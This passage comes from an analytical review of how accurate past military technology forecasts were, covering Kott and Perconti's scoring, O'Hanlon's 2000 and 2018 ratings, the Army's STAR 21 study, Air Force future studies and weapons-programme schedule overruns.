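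Kott and Perconti did not publish arrival dates for their 81 statements, so nobody can rescore them in this way. If someone could, some of the forecasts counted as successes would certainly become failures. For instance, drones were scouting for the Israeli army in 1982, so a forecast of scout drones by 2020 would have missed the window by decades.

How partial hits are scored matters less. The State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own forecasts, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its accuracy is 48% if only full hits count and 57% if each partial hit counts as half.

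The choice of sources can affect measured accuracy as much as the scoring rules do. Using the same rules for both, Mullins found that 68% of the forecasts in NASA's *Outlook for Space* succeeded, but only 18% (11 of 61) of those in Gordon and Helmer's report. Kott and Perconti used five sources and kept only the statements with enough technical detail to judge, while the Tauri Group's Pentagon studies covered hundreds of documents on all kinds of technology. Writers who describe a particular weapon in detail may know more about it than the average technology forecaster knows about their subject, which would raise Kott and Perconti's score.

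Kott and Perconti scored tentative statements as firm predictions, whereas Mullins's rules excluded such statements. This probably lowered the accuracy Kott and Perconti found, so the gap between the two studies might have been larger if both had followed the same practice.

Kott and Perconti defend their 76% by citing other long-range studies with similar results. One is Parente and Anderson-Parente (2011), who checked 18 scenarios for mental health care that forecasters had considered in 1981. The forecasters expected nine to happen within 30 years and nine not to, and they were right about 13, or 72%. Like Kott and Perconti's study, this one tested whether things happened by a set date. It supports the view that informed people can often tell what will exist in 30 years, but it doesn't measure how well they can predict when it will arrive.

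The 76% is therefore a guide to whether a forecast technology will exist in some form by its predicted date. The Tauri Group's studies are the better guide to whether it will arrive within a few years of that date. For forecasts looking more than ten years ahead, their estimates of that chance range from about one in seven to just over one in three.

### Were the forecasts too early or too late?

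Fye and colleagues found that forecasters were as likely to overestimate as to underestimate how long an event would take to occur. Mullins reported the same in 2018. If this were true of military technology, planners could use an expert's date as their central estimate without adjusting it.

But unfulfilled forecasts, which are the most likely to have been too optimistic, have no signed error and so are left out of the average. Seven of the ten devices above are in use, with signed errors of −12, −9, −7, +1, +8, +9 and +10 years. These add up to zero, so the forecaster seems to have no bias. The other three devices were due in 2015 and are still not in use at the end of 2026, so each is at least 11 years late. Counting each as 11 years late raises the average to +3.3 years, and that average will keep rising until all three are in use.

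In Mullins's sample, 236 of the 423 forecasts had come true and had a signed error. Their average error, weighting each method by its number of forecasts, was about −1 year, so events came slightly earlier than predicted. This average excludes the other 187 forecasts, or 44% of the sample.

The problem is worst for experts. Their average of −6.3 years makes them look strongly pessimistic, but it comes from only 19 of 58 forecasts. Almost all the other 39 date from 1964, and no forecast in the sample looked more than 36 years ahead, so they were due by 2000. Any that had not come true by 2018 were at least 18 years late. Seven such forecasts would be enough to make the average positive. If all 39 were 18 years late, the average would be about +10 years.

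Some of the 39 forecasts may not involve overdue inventions. The analysts did not look for a date if a forecast of no change proved wrong, and a forecast of average growth over a fixed period can fail without anything being late. The true average for experts is therefore uncertain, but only a few overdue inventions would reverse its sign.

Several of the early arrivals are also doubtful. Gordon and Helmer's panel predicted that soldiers would have a light, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984. Mullins's researchers noted that the bazooka had entered service in 1942, and suspected that they had misunderstood the forecast. In 1975, NASA predicted which antennas its deep-space stations would have in 1985. Open Philanthropy found that the analysts had scored this forecast as 13 years too pessimistic because the antennas were already there in 1972. The analysts had treated a description of the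 stations in 1985 as a prediction of when they would first have those antennas.

Mullins removed the most extreme errors, including some of these cases, before calculating the averages. Of the 12 forecasts removed, nine were for events that came earlier than predicted and three for events that came later. Five of the nine early events had happened before they were forecast, so they are hardly evidence of pessimism about the future. The antenna forecast, with an error of only 13 years, was not removed.

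The treatment of date ranges added to the bias. Mullins's data, as Muehlhauser quotes them, list the forecast by Gordon and Helmer's panel for the arrival of reliable weather forecasting as "between 1972 and 1988", which are the panel's quartiles. The rules measured errors from the midpoint of a range. Here the midpoint is 1980, five years later than the panel's median, so any arrival would look five years earlier relative to the forecast than it was. The midpoint falls later than the median whenever the later quartile is further from the median than the earlier one.

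Other scoring decisions pulled the average towards zero. Open Philanthropy found that many forecasts that involved no arrival date had been given an error of zero years. Forecasts that do not concern timing include one that fusion power would not be a significant source of energy in 2000, and one that Africa's population would grow by 2.7% a year between 1965 and 2000.

A median would handle unfulfilled forecasts better than an average, because they can be ranked after all the others even if no one knows when, or whether, they will come true. The median signed error was −6 years for the 19 expert forecasts with recorded arrival dates. When the other 39 are ranked after them, the median falls among the forecasts with no recorded arrival.

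## Would predicting little change have done better?

Predicting little change would have beaten at least one careful forecast by the share of predictions that came true. In a 2000 book, O'Hanlon rated how much he expected each of 29 kinds of military technology to change by 2020. He graded those ratings in 2018, in *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020*, and left 19 of them unchanged. Predicting moderate change for all 29 would have matched 24 of his revised ratings.

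### The revolution in military affairs

O'Hanlon wrote the book to challenge the popular idea that the world was entering a "revolution in military affairs". In the early 1990s the Office of Net Assessment, an internal Pentagon think tank, concluded that such a revolution was probably beginning. Andrew Krepinevich, a leading proponent, recounts in *The Unfinished Revolution in Military Affairs* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2003) that the Pentagon's leaders soon agreed. Supporters expected changes as large as those of the 1930s and 1940s, which brought blitzkrieg, carrier warfare and nuclear weapons. They often cited Moore's Law, under which computing power doubles every 18 to 24 months, and argued that rockets, ground vehicles and other equipment were starting to improve at a similar pace.

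If they were right, the United States had to change its priorities. Some wanted to cut overseas deployments, or to take combat units out of normal service to test new equipment, and spend the savings on innovation. In *Putting the digital revolution in context* (Defense News, 2021), O'Hanlon partly blames the same optimism for two later mistakes. Some supporters predicted that NATO air power would easily intimidate Serbian militias in Kosovo in 1999, but pilots who stayed above 15,000 feet to avoid air defences had little chance of finding small groups of soldiers through cloud. He thinks this optimism also influenced Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's decision to invade Iraq with a small force in 2003. He accepts that political misjudgements contributed to both mistakes.

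By 2003 even Krepinevich thought it was too early to say the revolution had arrived. Precision-guided weapons had risen from 7% of the bombs dropped on Iraq in 1991 to about 70% in 2003. But he argued that American forces had become better at a familiar kind of war, whereas a revolution would have created a new kind. O'Hanlon likewise describes most progress since 2000 as a matter of degree. They disagreed about whether a larger change was coming, and neither offered a measurable test to settle this.

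### How O'Hanlon made his forecast

O'Hanlon examined the claim one technology at a time, because if change was as broad as the claim's supporters believed, many separate technologies should have been heading for dramatic improvement. He started with basic physics to establish what was possible. He then read the scientific, engineering and defence literature to see what laboratories were working on. Finally, he asked experts, including some at the major US weapons laboratories, to comment on his estimates.

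Physics was enough to reject some predictions. Some people expected new sensors to make the oceans "transparent", but electromagnetic radiation such as light and radar generally penetrates no more than 100 to 200 metres of water, and sonar was already mature. Research trends counted against other predictions. O'Hanlon found nothing in engine or armour development to support the idea that light vehicles travelling at up to 200 km/h would replace heavy tanks. He considered 20 years a suitable horizon because weapons develop so slowly that the equipment of 2020 was often already in laboratories in 2000.

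He rated the expected change in each technology as moderate, high or revolutionary. Moderate meant that speed, range or some other characteristic would improve by a few percent to roughly 20%, and high meant perhaps 50 to 100%. Revolutionary meant that forces would be able to do important things they could not attempt before. He expected revolutionary change only in computer hardware and software. He rated eight technologies high, including robotics, chemical sensors and nonlethal weapons, and the other 19 moderate, including ships, armour, fuels and lasers.

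### Counting the ratings

The table compares the ratings O'Hanlon gave in 2000 with the ones he thought correct in 2018.

| Rating in 2000 | Technologies | Moderate in 2018 | High in 2018 | Revolutionary in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 19 | 17 | 2 | 0 |
| High | 8 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Revolutionary | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 29 | 24 | 2 | 3 |

He was right about 19 of the 29 technologies, or 66%. Both of his revolutionary ratings were correct, as were 17 of his 19 moderate ones. The other two, radar and missiles, changed more than he had predicted. All eight of his high ratings were wrong. Robotics turned out to be revolutionary, and the other seven technologies changed only moderately.

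Predicting moderate change for everything would have scored 24 out of 29, or 83%. In 2000, anyone who trusted Moore's Law could have done even better by predicting revolutionary change in computer hardware and software and moderate change everywhere else, which would have scored 26, or 90%. This rule was close to O'Hanlon's own argument that other technologies were not keeping pace with computers, and he lost accuracy where he departed from it.

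Yet the share of correct ratings is a poor guide to which forecast was most useful. A planner would most want advance warning of the five technologies that changed more than moderately: computer hardware, computer software, robotics, radar and missiles. The next table shows how many of these five each forecast would have identified, and how many false alarms it would have given by rating a technology above moderate when it changed only moderately.

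| Forecast | Correct ratings | Picked out, of five | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate for everything | 24 (83%) | 0 | 0 |
| Revolutionary for computers, moderate for the rest | 26 (90%) | 2 | 0 |
| O'Hanlon in 2000 | 19 (66%) | 3 | 7 |
| Revolutionary for everything | 3 (10%) | 5 | 24 |

Predicting moderate change for everything is the most accurate approach because most technologies changed only moderately, but it could never identify an important change in advance. Being wrong about robotics lowers its score no more than being wrong about fuels would have. The last row exaggerates the view O'Hanlon was arguing against, since its supporters did not rate these 29 technologies, but it does show that his caution was closer to the truth than expecting a revolution in every technology.

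The comparison is closer when we count how far each rating missed, instead of only whether it missed. O'Hanlon made ten errors of one step each, for a total of ten steps. Predicting moderate change for everything would have produced two errors of one step and three of two steps, for a total of eight. If a two-step error counts four times as much as a one-step error, O'Hanlon does better, scoring 10 against 14, where lower is better.

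The evidence that he could spot important changes is still weak. Someone who picked ten of the 29 technologies at random would have found at least three of the five about 21% of the time. Two of his three successes were hardware and software, which Moore's Law already pointed to. Compared with the computer rule, his other eight high ratings added one success, robotics, and seven false alarms. They were an improvement only if early warning about robotics did more good than the seven false alarms did harm. That may be so, because a false alarm sometimes does little harm. O'Hanlon notes that the Pentagon already investigates virtually any technology with major implications for defence.

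How well pessimism does also depends on which forecasts are on the list. O'Hanlon's list covered whole fields, including slow-moving ones such as ships and explosives. Most of Kott and Perconti's 81 statements described new devices or uses that some writer had singled out as promising. The statements' average mark of 0.76 implies that someone who denied every one of those predictions would have scored only about 18–30%, depending on the unknown marks for the five statements with which a pessimist would have agreed. A pessimist who knew which of the devices already existed would have done better, but "little will change" works much better for predicting rates of improvement than for predicting whether a promising device will exist.

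### How reliable are the grades?

O'Hanlon gave himself an A-minus, which is reasonable for his main argument, that no broad revolution was coming, but generous for the individual ratings. Some of the correct ratings were also easy, because the F-35 fighter, the Virginia-class submarine and other major systems of 2020 were already in development in 2000. He admits that it is almost too grandiose to call his views on them predictions.

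He also graded his own forecasts, using categories he calls subjective and somewhat imprecise. Infrared detectors became up to 100 times more sensitive in 20 years, measured in pixels per array, but he kept them in the moderate category because infrared radiation still cannot pass through water or metal. He also kept jet engines at moderate, although modern fighter engines typically have twice the thrust of the previous generation's. He raised missiles to high, although he describes their progress as evolutionary.

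Robotics is the most important doubtful case. O'Hanlon's 2018 companion paper, *Forecasting Change in Military Technology, 2020-2040*, defines revolutionary change as progress that makes old weapons and tactics obsolete. His retrospective says that drones were important in niche areas but had generally not displaced older systems. By that definition, robotics had not undergone a revolution by 2018, and his original rating of "high" was correct.

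An independent grader could reverse the result, depending mainly on how they graded the seven technologies that O'Hanlon lowered from high to moderate. Each one restored to high would give him a point and take one from the rule of predicting moderate change for everything, so restoring three would put him ahead by 22 to 21. Correcting robotics to high would raise his score only to 20, still four behind. Raising infrared sensors and jet engines to high would not change the gap, because both forecasts had rated them moderate and both would lose two points.

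Radio-frequency weapons may be one case where predicting little change would have done better. O'Hanlon lowered his rating for them because they could still do little in the field. Kott and Perconti's judges gave high marks to forecasts of such weapons, but they used a more lenient test.

### What O'Hanlon missed

O'Hanlon attributes his error on robotics partly to having studied each technology separately, which led him to underestimate what they could do together. Small, cheap computers made many other devices more capable, especially in combination with better sensors and communications. In hindsight his ratings seem inconsistent, since he expected a revolution in computers but not in the machines that computers would control.

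War also created a demand for drones that nobody could have predicted from laboratory research in 2000. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American forces wanted aircraft that could search for al-Qaeda members and strike them without risking a pilot. Drones were less politically visible than the alternatives. By 2018 the Pentagon owned about 20,000 unmanned vehicles of various types. O'Hanlon concludes that progress in a technology is easier to predict than how armed forces will combine it with other technologies and change the way they fight.

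His other large miss does not appear in the count because it fell outside his 29 technologies. He correctly predicted that computers would improve enormously, but did not adequately foresee how vulnerable they would make the forces that depended on them. In 2017 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that it could confidently vouch for the computer security of almost no major US weapon system. O'Hanlon thinks this vulnerability may be the most consequential development of the period. Others noticed the danger fairly early. In 2003 Krepinevich asked how the United States would defend an information infrastructure that, by some accounts, was among the world's most vulnerable.

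### The forecast for 2020 to 2040

In his companion paper, O'Hanlon made a less cautious forecast for the next 20 years. He expected faster change than in the previous two decades and wrote that "the revolution may really happen this time". He added ten categories to his list, including AI and offensive cyber operations.

He thought the odds of major AI breakthroughs were high, and expected computers and robotics to keep changing quickly. Swarms of small robots might share information, concentrate their attacks where defences were weakest, and sometimes decide for themselves when to use force. He also listed lasers, rail guns (electromagnetic guns), reusable rockets and hypersonic missiles among the technologies that might advance very fast. But he added that all this "may or may not" amount to a revolution, so little could prove the overall forecast wrong. In 2021 he was still wary of predicting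 change on the scale seen in the Second World War. His later brief, Brookings' *Military innovation and technological change*, attributes the prospect of faster change mostly to the cyber realm.

His earlier record gave readers a reason to trust some of these predictions more than others. He had been right about computers and too cautious about robotics, but most of the new weapons and sensors he was hopeful about had fallen short of his expectations. As of late 2026, about a third of the way through the period, events have mostly followed the same pattern.

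Robotics has moved at least as fast as O'Hanlon expected. By 2025 Ukraine was building drones by the million. He had warned that small drones could attack parked aircraft, and in Brookings' *The role of AI in future warfare* he imagined quadcopters, each carrying several kilograms of explosives, attacking NATO air bases. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled 117 small drones into Russia in trucks and used them to destroy bombers on their airfields. O'Hanlon had foreseen this danger to aircraft, although he described a self-directing swarm and each Ukrainian drone had its own human operator.

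AI has advanced quickly too, though its use in weapons is harder to score. O'Hanlon's examples in 2018 were systems that picked out missiles in photographs or people in crowds. By 2026 AI agents could write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. He also expected automated hacking that continually adapted to a target's defences. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese government had used its model to do most of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations.

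Autonomous killing is a less clear case. O'Hanlon cited General Paul Selva, then the second-ranking US military officer, who estimated in 2016 that the United States was about a decade from being able to build a robot that could decide when to shoot and whom to kill. Some drones in Ukraine can already follow a target after jamming cuts their radio link, but a person has usually chosen the target. Selva said the United States had no plans to build such a robot, so its absence from American forces would not show that his estimate was wrong.

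Other predictions are specific enough to check, but it is too early to do so. O'Hanlon calculated that 200 to 500 robotic submersibles, acting as mobile mines and costing at most several hundred million dollars, could make it very difficult for ships to approach the port of Riga. He noted that a 2013 RAND study had put the technology for such networks at readiness levels 1 to 3, well short of a working prototype.

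O'Hanlon wrote that rail guns might soon replace traditional guns on some major ships, but the US Navy gave up on them three years later.

The record on lasers is mixed. O'Hanlon cited a plan to build a prototype laser by 2021 that would protect fighter aircraft from missiles, but the US Air Force ended that programme in 2024 without flying the laser on a fighter. *Deeper Looks*, a 2021 forecast from ODNI, the office that oversees US intelligence agencies, described directed-energy weapons as unproven in combat and said only that they might be used on battlefields in 2040. But Israel disclosed in 2025 that it had already shot down drones with lasers during its war with Hezbollah. O'Hanlon thought lasers were best suited to this kind of short-range defence, since their power falls with distance and bad weather limits their use.

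## How did the armed forces' own studies of the future turn out?

Few people have checked these studies forecast by forecast. The main exception is STAR 21, which the US Army commissioned in the late 1980s. In 2008 Army scientists gave it an overall grade of C. They listed about a third of its predictions as roughly right and most of the rest as too optimistic. Retrospectives on the Air Force's studies mostly assess how much influence they had. For two well-known visions of future war, Army After Next and Joint Vision 2020, the main assessments come from a participant and a critic.

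### The Army's STAR 21 study

The Army paid for STAR 21 (*Strategic Technologies for the Army of the Twenty-First Century*), which committees of the National Research Council finished in 1992. The committees looked about 15 years ahead in eight fields of applied technology, and about 30 years ahead in a separate forecast of research trends.

Lyons, Chait and Willcox, of the National Defense University, checked the results for the Army's chief scientist in *An Assessment of the Science and Technology Predictions in the Army's STAR21* (2008). They sent senior scientists in the Army's laboratories the relevant parts of the study, mostly from its summary volume, and interviewed them, usually by telephone or e-mail. Each section received a grade from A to F. The table gives the grades for the 15-year forecasts, with examples of the reviewers' findings.

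| Field | Grade | Judged about right | Error or omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing, AI and robotics | C | Computer networks on the battlefield | Missed the World Wide Web |
| Electronics and sensors | B | Silicon would remain the main material for chips | Expected uses for vacuum transistors |
| Optics and directed energy | C | Short-wavelength infrared sensors | Expected free-electron lasers to destroy missiles |
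| Biotechnology | B | Sensors based on biological molecules | Expected ways to strengthen soldiers' immune systems |
| Advanced materials | B | Composites made with resins | Expected faster progress on metal composites |
| Propulsion and power | C | Diesel engines that recover energy from their exhaust | Expected faster progress on electromagnetic guns |
| Advanced manufacturing | D | None named | Expected armies to make parts in combat zones |
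| Environment and atmosphere | B | Local weather forecasts a few hours ahead | Expected better predictions of how toxic clouds spread |

The 11 sections on research trends received six Bs, four Cs and a D, although only about half of the 30 years they covered had passed. The average across all 19 sections was between B and C. The grades don't measure accuracy alone, because the reviewers also marked sections down for what they left out. They complained that both manufacturing sections, the only two to get a D, were too short.

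The reviewers' lists of individual topics are more useful. Lyons and colleagues also marked the topics they considered most important to the Army.

| Judgement in 2008 | Topics | Most important to the Army |
|---|---|---|
| About right | 28 | 9 |
| Underestimated progress | 6 | 5 |
| Overestimated progress | 27 | 8 |
| Wrong | 23 | 3 |
| Missed entirely | 22 | 12 |

Lyons and colleagues concluded that about a quarter of the predictions were about right, but their total included the missed topics, which nobody had predicted. Without those, the share is 28 out of 84, or 33%. Under by-date scoring, the six technologies that progressed faster than expected would also count as right, raising the share to 40%. These figures are approximate, partly because a few topics, including neural networks, are listed as both overestimated and wrong.

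Even 40% is far below the 76% that Kott and Perconti found at longer horizons. One likely reason is that the STAR 21 committees often predicted a particular technical route, such as gallium arsenide signal processors or tungsten armour-piercing rounds, whereas Kott and Perconti's statements mostly described what a weapon would do. A forecast that drones will scout for the army can come true whatever their chips are made of. The STAR 21 reviewers also tended to ask whether the US Army was using a technology, while Kott and Perconti accepted a working version in any developed country.

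The forecasts erred mostly on the side of optimism. The reviewers listed 27 topics on which progress had been slower than expected and six on which it had been faster. Nearly all of the 23 "wrong" predictions were of things that had not happened.

Yet the committees also overlooked much that did happen, including the web, the spread of personal computers and wireless communication, cheap satellite-navigation receivers, and robots that could deal with roadside bombs. These oversights mattered more to the Army than the predictions that failed. Lyons and colleagues put 17 of the 28 topics that the committees had missed or underestimated in the most important group, compared with 11 of the 50 that the committees had overestimated or got wrong. Hindsight explains some of this difference, because a technology that never arrived had little chance to become important, and reviewers would hardly notice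 the omission of something that came to nothing.

The count of missed topics is probably too high as well. STAR 21 did include satellite navigation and very small drones, but in parts that the reviewers were not asked to grade. Specialists may also be quick to notice when their own subject is missing, which could explain why control theory and several methods of chemical modelling are on the list.

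### Why STAR 21 went wrong

Timing explains part of this. The Army conceived the study in 1988, and the committees finished just before web browsers became popular. The Air Force's *New World Vistas*, completed three years later when people were already using the web, covered the internet, wireless networks and handheld satellite navigation. Lyons and colleagues thought it was difficult to see much beyond five years in some fast-moving fields, and recommended studying those fields together, separately from slower ones such as armour.

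The end of the Cold War also removed the demand for some technologies. A manufacturer built a plant to make titanium reinforced with silicon carbide fibres, which the reviewers considered a great material, but closed it for lack of sales. The committees had pictured ground radar that searched the sky for aircraft and missiles, but by 2008 the Army wanted radar that could find roadside bombs.

The reviewers' verdicts also need some caution. Lyons, a former director of the Army Research Laboratory, was one of the two reviewers of the computing section. The reviewers also sometimes gave forecasts credit for plans. They counted an integrated propulsion system for ground vehicles as about right because it was "going to happen". They also thought the Army might have electromagnetic artillery by 2025 if a planned demonstration succeeded, but the Army does not have it.

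Other verdicts now look too harsh. In 2008 the reviewers classed the forecasts about neural networks as wrong because the Army had found little use for them. They did the same with forecasts about RISC chips, which use a simplified set of instructions. Neural networks are now the basis of most AI, and RISC chips run nearly every smartphone. The committees' 15-year forecasts expected both technologies too early, but classing them as "wrong" doesn't distinguish technologies that arrived late from those that failed.

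### The Air Force's studies

For *Toward New Horizons* (1945), General Arnold wanted von Kármán to tell him what air power would look like in five years, or ten, or sixty-five, with no fixed date. Von Kármán's interim report that August listed eight "fundamental realities" of future air war, including aircraft much faster than sound, pilotless weapons with ranges of thousands of miles, missiles that home in on aircraft, and flight unaffected by darkness or weather.

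Much of this came true, but von Kármán gave no dates, so its timing can't be scored. One of the eight, that small amounts of explosive would destroy several square miles, was already true when he submitted the report two weeks after the atomic bombing of Hiroshima. His clearest failure was nuclear propulsion, which he hoped would give aircraft unlimited range. The United States worked on it until 1961, but no aircraft has flown on nuclear power. Daso, a historian attached to the Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board, pointed out in *New World Vistas* (1999) that the largest omission was the computer, and added that few people saw a great need for computers in the age of the slide rule.

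Gorn concluded that none of the Air Force's five studies up to 1986 was a complete success. But he judged them by whether they had served their original purpose, influenced people, started new projects and affected research budgets, and a study could do all four with poor forecasts. The one from Woods Hole, Massachusetts, had almost no effect because the Soviet Union launched Sputnik between the study's two summer sessions, and the Air Force's leaders lost interest in a balanced survey of technology.

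*Project Forecast* (1964) is easier to check because it covered a definite period, 1965 to 1975. General Bernard Schriever, who had led the development of America's intercontinental missiles, directed nearly 500 contributors from the armed forces, industry and universities. According to Gorn, the study led to the C-5 transport aircraft, more efficient jet engines and the use of strong, light composites in aircraft. The C-5 was in service by 1970, although it weighed less than half as much as the largest transports the study's panels had thought possible.

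The panels also wanted a strike aircraft and a transport that could take off vertically. The strike aircraft arrived on time, but it was the British Harrier. The US Marine Corps didn't put a transport, the V-22 Osprey, into service until 2007, 32 years after the forecast period ended.

Schriever's command blamed such delays on a lack of money. In 1966 its staff estimated that budget cuts had pushed three projects back from the 1970s to the 1980s: composites, more accurate missile guidance, and a crewed aircraft that could fly at four to eight times the speed of sound. Composites and guidance improved greatly, but 60 years later no air force has a crewed aircraft that fast in service, so funding in the 1960s can't be the whole explanation.

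The Scientific Advisory Board, under the physicist Gene McCall, wrote *New World Vistas* (1995), which looked 10 to 20 years ahead. In 1999 Daso thought it was too early to judge the study, and no one seems to have scored it systematically since. Its main conclusions have a mixed record. Armed drones became common, and by 2006 American aircraft were dropping supplies in Afghanistan on satellite-guided parachutes. McCall's panels also expected drones that could strike anywhere on Earth within minutes, and large aircraft carrying laser or other directed-energy weapons. Such drones do not exist. The Pentagon destroyed a missile with an airborne laser in a 2010 test but then cancelled the project.

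There doesn't seem to be a systematic check of *Air Force 2025* either, although its date has passed. Air University, the Air Force's college system, carried out the study in 1995 and 1996 and ranked 43 possible systems across six imagined futures. The team expected the Air Force to be oriented far more towards space than air, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force 2025* (1996), and discussed whether to create a separate "Space Force". The United States did create one in 2019, but the Air Force still mainly flies aircraft. The team also thought that most of the systems the Air Force would rely on in 2025 were already in use or development, and that prediction has held up better.

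Where independent checks of the forecasts are missing, the Air Force's own praise has taken their place. In 1994 it reissued two of the 1945 reports, under Gorn and von Kármán's names, as *Prophecy Fulfilled*. James Doolittle, a later chairman of the Scientific Advisory Board, called *Toward New Horizons* the most important thing the board or its predecessor had ever done. Daso observed that speakers invoked Arnold and von Kármán whenever the Air Force began another major study. The Air Force clearly valued the work, but its praise is weak evidence that the forecasts were accurate.

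### Army After Next

In 1995 the Army's chief of staff asked Major General Robert Scales to study what land warfare would be like in 2025. The Army acted on the forecast from Scales's project, Army After Next. Scales gives his own account of the project in *Forecasting the Future of Warfare* (2018).

His team started from a problem that had embarrassed the Army in the 1991 Gulf War. A light force could reach a war quickly but might be too weak to fight, while a heavy force might arrive too late. The planners looked for a solution mainly through war games. In the first, they assumed that ground units could fly directly from the United States into battle. A scientist from DARPA, a Pentagon research agency, stopped the game to explain that physics and the Army's dependence on fossil fuels made this impossible. The planners added bases closer to the fighting but found that enemy weapons of mass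 destruction could reach them, so they had to add air defences, which needed their own transport.

The resulting vision was of a force made up of self-contained brigades of about 5,000 soldiers, with light vehicles and few supplies. The brigades would move by air, and constant drone surveillance would make up for their thinner armour. The Army tried to build this force through Future Combat Systems, the cancelled programme that Kott also criticised. Scales puts the loss at $18 billion, slightly below Kott's figure.

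Scales thinks the army had the right ideas but committed to them too early. In his terms, an army "locks in" when it turns a vision into programmes and units. If it locks in too late, it perfects the weapons of the last war. He considers Future Combat Systems a case of "early lock", because the essential technologies were not ready in 2000. He writes that most of them matured about 12 years later, after the programme had been cancelled.

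If Scales's dates are right, the technologies matured around 2012, 13 years before his team's target of 2025. The original forecast was therefore not optimistic, but the judgement that the Army could start building the force soon after 2000 was. A planner can have a sound 30-year forecast and still waste billions by treating it as a plan for the next ten years.

But Scales is judging his own project, and he doesn't list the technologies that matured. Drones and digital networks fit his account, but light vehicles able to replace tanks don't, because O'Hanlon judged in 2018 that armour had improved only moderately since 2000. If the Army had waited until 2012, it might have had the network and the drones but still lacked the vehicles the plan depended on.

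The Army did better with a less ambitious alternative. In 1999 it decided to equip light infantry brigades with an existing eight-wheeled vehicle, the Stryker, until the future force was ready. Scales considers these brigades invaluable in the early part of the Iraq War, which nobody had predicted when the Army chose the vehicle. He admits that his team completely failed to foresee the world after the attacks of 11 September 2001. When choosing possible wars to study, the team had ruled out Africa, South Asia and the Americas because it thought the United States had no vital interests there.

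### Joint Vision 2020

The Pentagon published *Joint Vision 2020* in 2000 as a guide for all the services. It predicted that information technology would make American forces faster, more precise and able to win any kind of conflict, which it called "full spectrum dominance". It said an enemy facing such a force might surrender after little resistance.

Andrew Bacevich, president of the Quincy Institute, a foreign-policy think tank, graded the document 20 years later in *Grading the Pentagon's Joint Vision 2020*, an article in The American Conservative. He called it a hoax that the Pentagon had played on itself. The march to Baghdad in 2003 went much as Joint Vision 2020 had described, but the war continued for years, as did the one in Afghanistan. Bacevich blames the document's omission of history, politics and culture, which help to explain why people keep fighting a better-equipped army.

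His essay is a polemic, and he concedes that the services had not fully put the vision into practice when the wars began. He does not test whether particular technologies arrived. American forces did become more precise and better connected after 2000, so a forecast confined to equipment might have scored well. The vision was wrong about what the equipment would achieve, which is also where Connable found forecasts of ground combat to be weak.

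### Forecasts and budgets

Many of these studies were also arguments for spending money on research. Arnold had asked von Kármán what share of the budget research should receive, and von Kármán proposed 5% of a year's wartime spending. He assumed the peacetime budget would be 15–20% of the wartime one, so research would take between a quarter and a third of the peacetime budget. According to Gorn, he also hurried to finish his study in the hope of preventing a plan to put long-range defence research under central civilian control.

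Similarly, one of Schriever's deputies said in 1966 that the purpose of *Project Forecast* was "to get the Air Force back into the airplane business" after a decade of missiles. Eugene Zuckert, the Air Force secretary who had commissioned it, denied this. But Schriever did publicise early findings to argue that crewed aircraft still had great potential, when many Pentagon officials doubted it. He also sent the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, proposed changes to the 1965 budget, which arrived on the day of President Kennedy's assassination and never entered the budget.

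By 1994 the suspicion was familiar enough for the Air Force secretary, Sheila Widnall, to address it. She told the Scientific Advisory Board that she did not want another internal "scrub to justify the Air Force science budget", according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *New World Vistas*.

An interest in funding could explain why the STAR 21 committees were so optimistic about the technologies they listed, but the evidence is not conclusive. Outside experts wrote the study, and their predictions were still far more often too early than too late. They may have been enthusiastic about their own fields without wanting anything from the Army. Lyons and colleagues could see that a committee's predictions were affected when it had too many members from one specialism or included someone with strong views.

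The same focus on military research may help explain the omissions. Businesses and their customers drove the spread of personal computers, the web and wireless communication, so a committee advising the Army on its own laboratories had less reason to study them. By the 1990s, Daso noted, the Air Force was becoming a customer for technology that industry had developed. The same study could therefore be too optimistic about military projects and neglect civilian ones. Moving every forecast date later would correct only the optimism.

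The Army scientists who graded STAR 21 told Lyons and colleagues that they already knew the trends in their own fields and did not need such a study. They still wanted more studies, because these helped them justify their programmes and budgets to the Army's leaders. Lyons and colleagues agreed, and recommended that outside committees write the studies because decision makers would find the results more credible.

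## How late do weapons programmes run against their own schedules?

Major American weapons programmes typically take 15–30% longer than their managers planned at the start of full development, and a few take more than twice as long. These overruns occur even though most of the managers are planning less than ten years ahead.

### Ten systems from the 1950s

RAND advised the Air Force on which weapons to develop, so it needed to know how far it could trust other people's estimates of cost and delivery. *Predictability of the Costs, Time, and Success of Development* (Marshall and Meckling, 1962; first circulated in 1959) covers 22 aircraft and missiles whose cost histories RAND had collected. For ten of them, it also compares an early estimate of when the system would become operational with the actual date.

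All ten programmes were late, by an average of two years and a range of about four months to five years. The ratio of actual to planned duration averaged 1.5 and ranged from 1.1 to 2.5. These figures imply that the original plans were for roughly two to six years. All ten schedules would count as wrong under by-date scoring, but four would pass under window scoring with its 30% allowance, one of them only just.

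Ten systems is a small sample, but Marshall and Meckling chose dates that kept the errors as small as was reasonable, and they knew of larger studies that tended to agree. They also warned that a standard correction would not be enough. Multiplying a four-year plan by 1.5 removes the average bias and gives six years, but going by the ratios in their sample, the programme could take anywhere between 4.4 and 10 years.

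Marshall and Meckling concluded that estimates improve as a project progresses and are better for modest projects than for ambitious ones. They gave figures only for production costs, but believed that delivery dates followed the same pattern. Technical experts sorted the 22 systems by the size of the technical advance, and two analysts separately adjusted the costs for inflation and for the number built. Costs rose to about 1.3 or 1.4 times the earliest estimate for small advances, and to between 3.4 and 5 times for large ones. Three of the ten most ambitious systems had only later estimates, and their costs rose by at most 20% from those. Costs for the other seven, which had early estimates, rose on average to between 4.4 and 6.7 times the estimate.

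### Programmes since the 1960s

Later studies mostly measure from Milestone B, the official start of full engineering development, to initial operational capability, when the first units have the system and can use and maintain it. Dwyer (2020), in *Understanding Acquisition Speed for the Defense Department's Costliest and Most Complex Programs*, combined RAND and Pentagon records of more than 200 programmes, counting some upgrades separately. The programmes took 6.9 years on average and exceeded their planned durations by an average of 31%. The median overrun was 15%, because a minority of very late programmes raised the average.

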